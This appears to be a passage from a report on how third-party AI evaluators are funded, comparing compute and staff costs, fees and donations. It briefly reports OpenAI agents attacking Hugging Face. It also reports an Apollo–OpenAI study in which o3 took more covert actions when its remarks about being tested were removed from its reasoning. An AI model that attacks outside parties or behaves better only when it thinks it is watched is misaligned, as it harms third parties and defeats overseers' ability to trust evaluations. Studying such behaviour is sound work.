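A longer investigation at the same daily rate would have cost about $4 million. The higher estimate implies daily credit use at least two and a half times as high. AI agents do much of the reading, so to catch their mistakes, a rigorous study would probably have several agents read the same records, compare answers and repeat the analysis when they disagreed.

The table compares the credits with staff costs, using the earlier rate of $400,000 per person per year and assuming that six people would conduct the longer study.

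| | Six-day inquiry | Two-month study |
|---|---|---|
| Model credits | About $400,000 | Over $10 million |
| Credits per day | About $67,000 | Over $167,000 |
| Staff | About $30,000 for three people | About $400,000 for six people |
| Credits compared with staff cost | About 13 times | At least 25 times |

Third-party AI evaluators spend much more on computing than on staff, unlike ordinary consultancies, which spend most of their budget on people. The organization with the cheapest computing is often the developer being evaluated.

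Routine tests can be far cheaper. HELM is a broad set of tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of running it on a commercial model at between $85 and $10,926, and the cost of the whole project, which covered 30 models, at roughly $100,000. METR spent about four times as much on one incident as the Stanford team spent on the first round of HELM. The comparison is loose because the two teams studied very different questions, but a supplier working for a fixed fee would find it much easier to make money running HELM than doing work like METR's.

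Repeated testing during training would add up even if each test were cheap. The same article describes Pythia, a family of 16 research models with 154 saved versions each, for a total of 2,464. At HELM's lowest price of $85, testing every version once would cost about $209,000. An embedded evaluator who wants to know when an unwanted behavior first appeared may need to test many versions, although testing a well-chosen sample would cost less.

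METR's $10 million study has no obvious customer. OpenAI would benefit most directly, because it needs to know why its agents attacked another company, and it could provide credits below list price. But a longer inquiry might produce more embarrassing findings, and OpenAI's competitors could learn from the published results without paying. Hugging Face, the victim, has good reason to want answers, but it controls few of the records and would share the benefits with every other possible target.

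A government could pay for a $10 million study on the public's behalf, though that is more than the UK institute has paid in any contract listed here. METR's donors are more likely to pay, but they would have to forgo funding a lot of other work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, so one study would have cost as much as two of them. Even the $71 million in later commitments would cover only seven such studies.

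The most realistic arrangement is that the developer supplies the computing and donors pay the investigators. Transluce's six-week review at OpenAI will work much like this. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its agreements with Transluce and the other assessors as part of meeting its commitments under the White House accord, so political pressure may make developers more willing to supply computing. But the developer would still influence which questions the investigators had enough computing to study.

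### The argument that fees neglect shared methods

A good evaluation method benefits developers that did not pay for it. Suppose a new test for deception costs $2 million to develop and would be worth $600,000 to each of five developers. The test is worth building because together they would gain $3 million, but no single developer would pay the full cost, and each would prefer to wait for another to do it. Each might still buy a $200,000 evaluation that uses an older method, because it would help with that developer's own release.

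The supplier could develop the test first and charge each developer $500,000 for a license, which would bring in $2.5 million. But it would have to find the first $2 million and risk the test failing. It would also have to keep nonpaying developers from using the test, usually by restricting access to the questions or software. These restrictions do little scientific harm in virology, where there are good reasons for secrecy anyway. They would do more harm if they kept researchers from checking a deception test of doubtful validity.

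Some important questions have no natural client. METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced software developers overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity. Neither a company that sells coding tools nor its competitors have much reason to commission such a trial, since the finding could hurt all of their sales. On a page that asks for donations, METR argues that independent funding has been "crucial" to its ability to pursue the most promising research directions. Despite METR's interest in making that claim, this trial is a good example of what it means.

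Fees also affect how people spend their time. In an advertisement with a January 2026 deadline, Apollo Research looked for an engineer to run evaluation campaigns "every couple of weeks" on models from major developers. At that pace, the engineer would run about 25 campaigns a year. The job called for someone who could work fast and improve the process, which is what a repeatable service needs. If researchers had to do this work for every model release, they could easily spend most of the year working to developers' deadlines.

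METR has been able to move away from routine testing. It published nine of its 15 model evaluation reports in 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026. Over roughly the same months of 2026, it produced its Frontier Risk Report and several studies of automation. If METR had depended on a fee of $300,000 per model, publishing seven fewer reports would have cost it $2.1 million. To avoid that loss, a manager might have asked the researchers to finish the paid tests first.

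METR also made the change because it found that it could not measure the most capable models reliably with its existing tasks, so more reports of the same kind would have been less informative. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from attacking METR's own computer systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. An evaluator that charged fees would also have needed new methods eventually, but it might have waited until clients stopped buying evaluations based on the old ones.

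### The argument that fees support research

Defenders of fees can point out that paid work also gives researchers something to study. Apollo says it has worked with all frontier developers on pre-deployment evaluations. Evaluators who test so many models can notice a new problem before it appears in models that academics can examine freely.

One such problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test and perhaps behave better because of it. Apollo and OpenAI studied it in OpenAI's o3 model by editing the model's written reasoning partway through a task. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed the model's remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they added such remarks.

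Together, the two results are good evidence that thinking about a test changed the model's behavior. Removing the remarks might have made the model act worse because the editing disrupted its reasoning, but adding remarks also involved editing, and the model then behaved better. An ordinary customer could not have run this experiment, because developers don't normally let customers edit a model's reasoning.

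This research depended on access, which evaluators can get without being paid by the developer. METR took no payment for its Frontier Risk Report, which relied on access to four developers' internal models. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes even deeper access, for which METR also refuses fees. A less well-known organization might find it harder to get this access without a paid contract. A small contract could be a new supplier's easiest way to build a relationship with the developer's staff and show that it can protect secrets.

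Fees can also pay for tools that help with both research and repeatable services. Apollo says in its advertisement that its internal software speeds up evaluations and allows its research to grow. If a $500,000 software system saved the evaluation team $300,000 a year on paid work, the savings would cover its cost in less than two years, and the researchers could use it for free. Apollo also advertised separately for research scientists, which could protect them from routine work. METR's donors paid for similar software, called Hawk, which METR released for others to use and at least one government unit already uses. A company that expected to make money from such software would have a reason to keep it private.

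The claim about stable income is weaker. OpenAI argues that good third-party evaluation needs stable funding and calls for continued investment in measurement science. But a developer can end a contract after one model, and many frontier projects last only weeks or months. A multi-year grant for general support is more stable while it lasts, although fees grow with demand and donations may not.

An evaluator could use its profits from services to pay for research. If Apollo took in $10 million a year in fees and kept 20% after costs, it could spend $2 million on any question it liked, more than its original grant from Open Philanthropy. But investors might prefer to spend that money on the product. Apollo has reserved some board seats for directors who are independent of its funders and can put its mission first. This gives the research some protection, but the company still has to earn enough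 to survive.

### What evidence would settle the disagreement?

The strongest evidence would be a record of what evaluators' staff worked on before and after their organizations began to rely on fees. The record would need to cover staff time as well as publications, because a company could publish the same number of papers by hiring more people while its best researchers did client work. No such record is public. US charities file annual tax returns that separate donations from service income, but the returns often appear more than a year late and don't show how researchers spend their time.

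Apollo is the most useful organization to watch, because it became a company at a known date and plans to keep expanding its research. It would support the critics if a smaller share of its staff did publishable research, and weaken their case if fees paid for more studies like the one on o3. If its research slows, the cause will be hard to identify, because Apollo also began raising investment and building products at about the time it became a company.

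Researchers could also study whether fee-funded methods spread by counting how many new tests each evaluator released, who paid to develop them, and whether other evaluators used them within two years. Donors provide most of the funding for METR's time horizon and Hawk, and SecureBio's virology test received grants before it earned license fees. The o3 study came from a joint project with a developer. These examples suggest that philanthropy matters more early in a method's life, but they are among the best-known successes and leave out confidential methods that clients paid for.

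Developers' contracts would be better evidence than evaluators' publications because they show what a paying customer asked for. If a contract set aside money to develop a method and let the evaluator share it with competitors, the customer was paying partly for research. The published excerpts of OpenAI's agreements do not show how much of any fee goes toward new methods.

Accenture and Anthropic could soon provide a much larger example. Anthropic expects to invest about $200 million a year in evaluation capacity. Spending 5% of that, or $10 million, on methods that other evaluators could check and use would pay for roughly one study a year like the one METR described. If all the money went toward staff and software for Anthropic's own assessments, the field would have many more evaluators but might still depend on donors to fund new methods.
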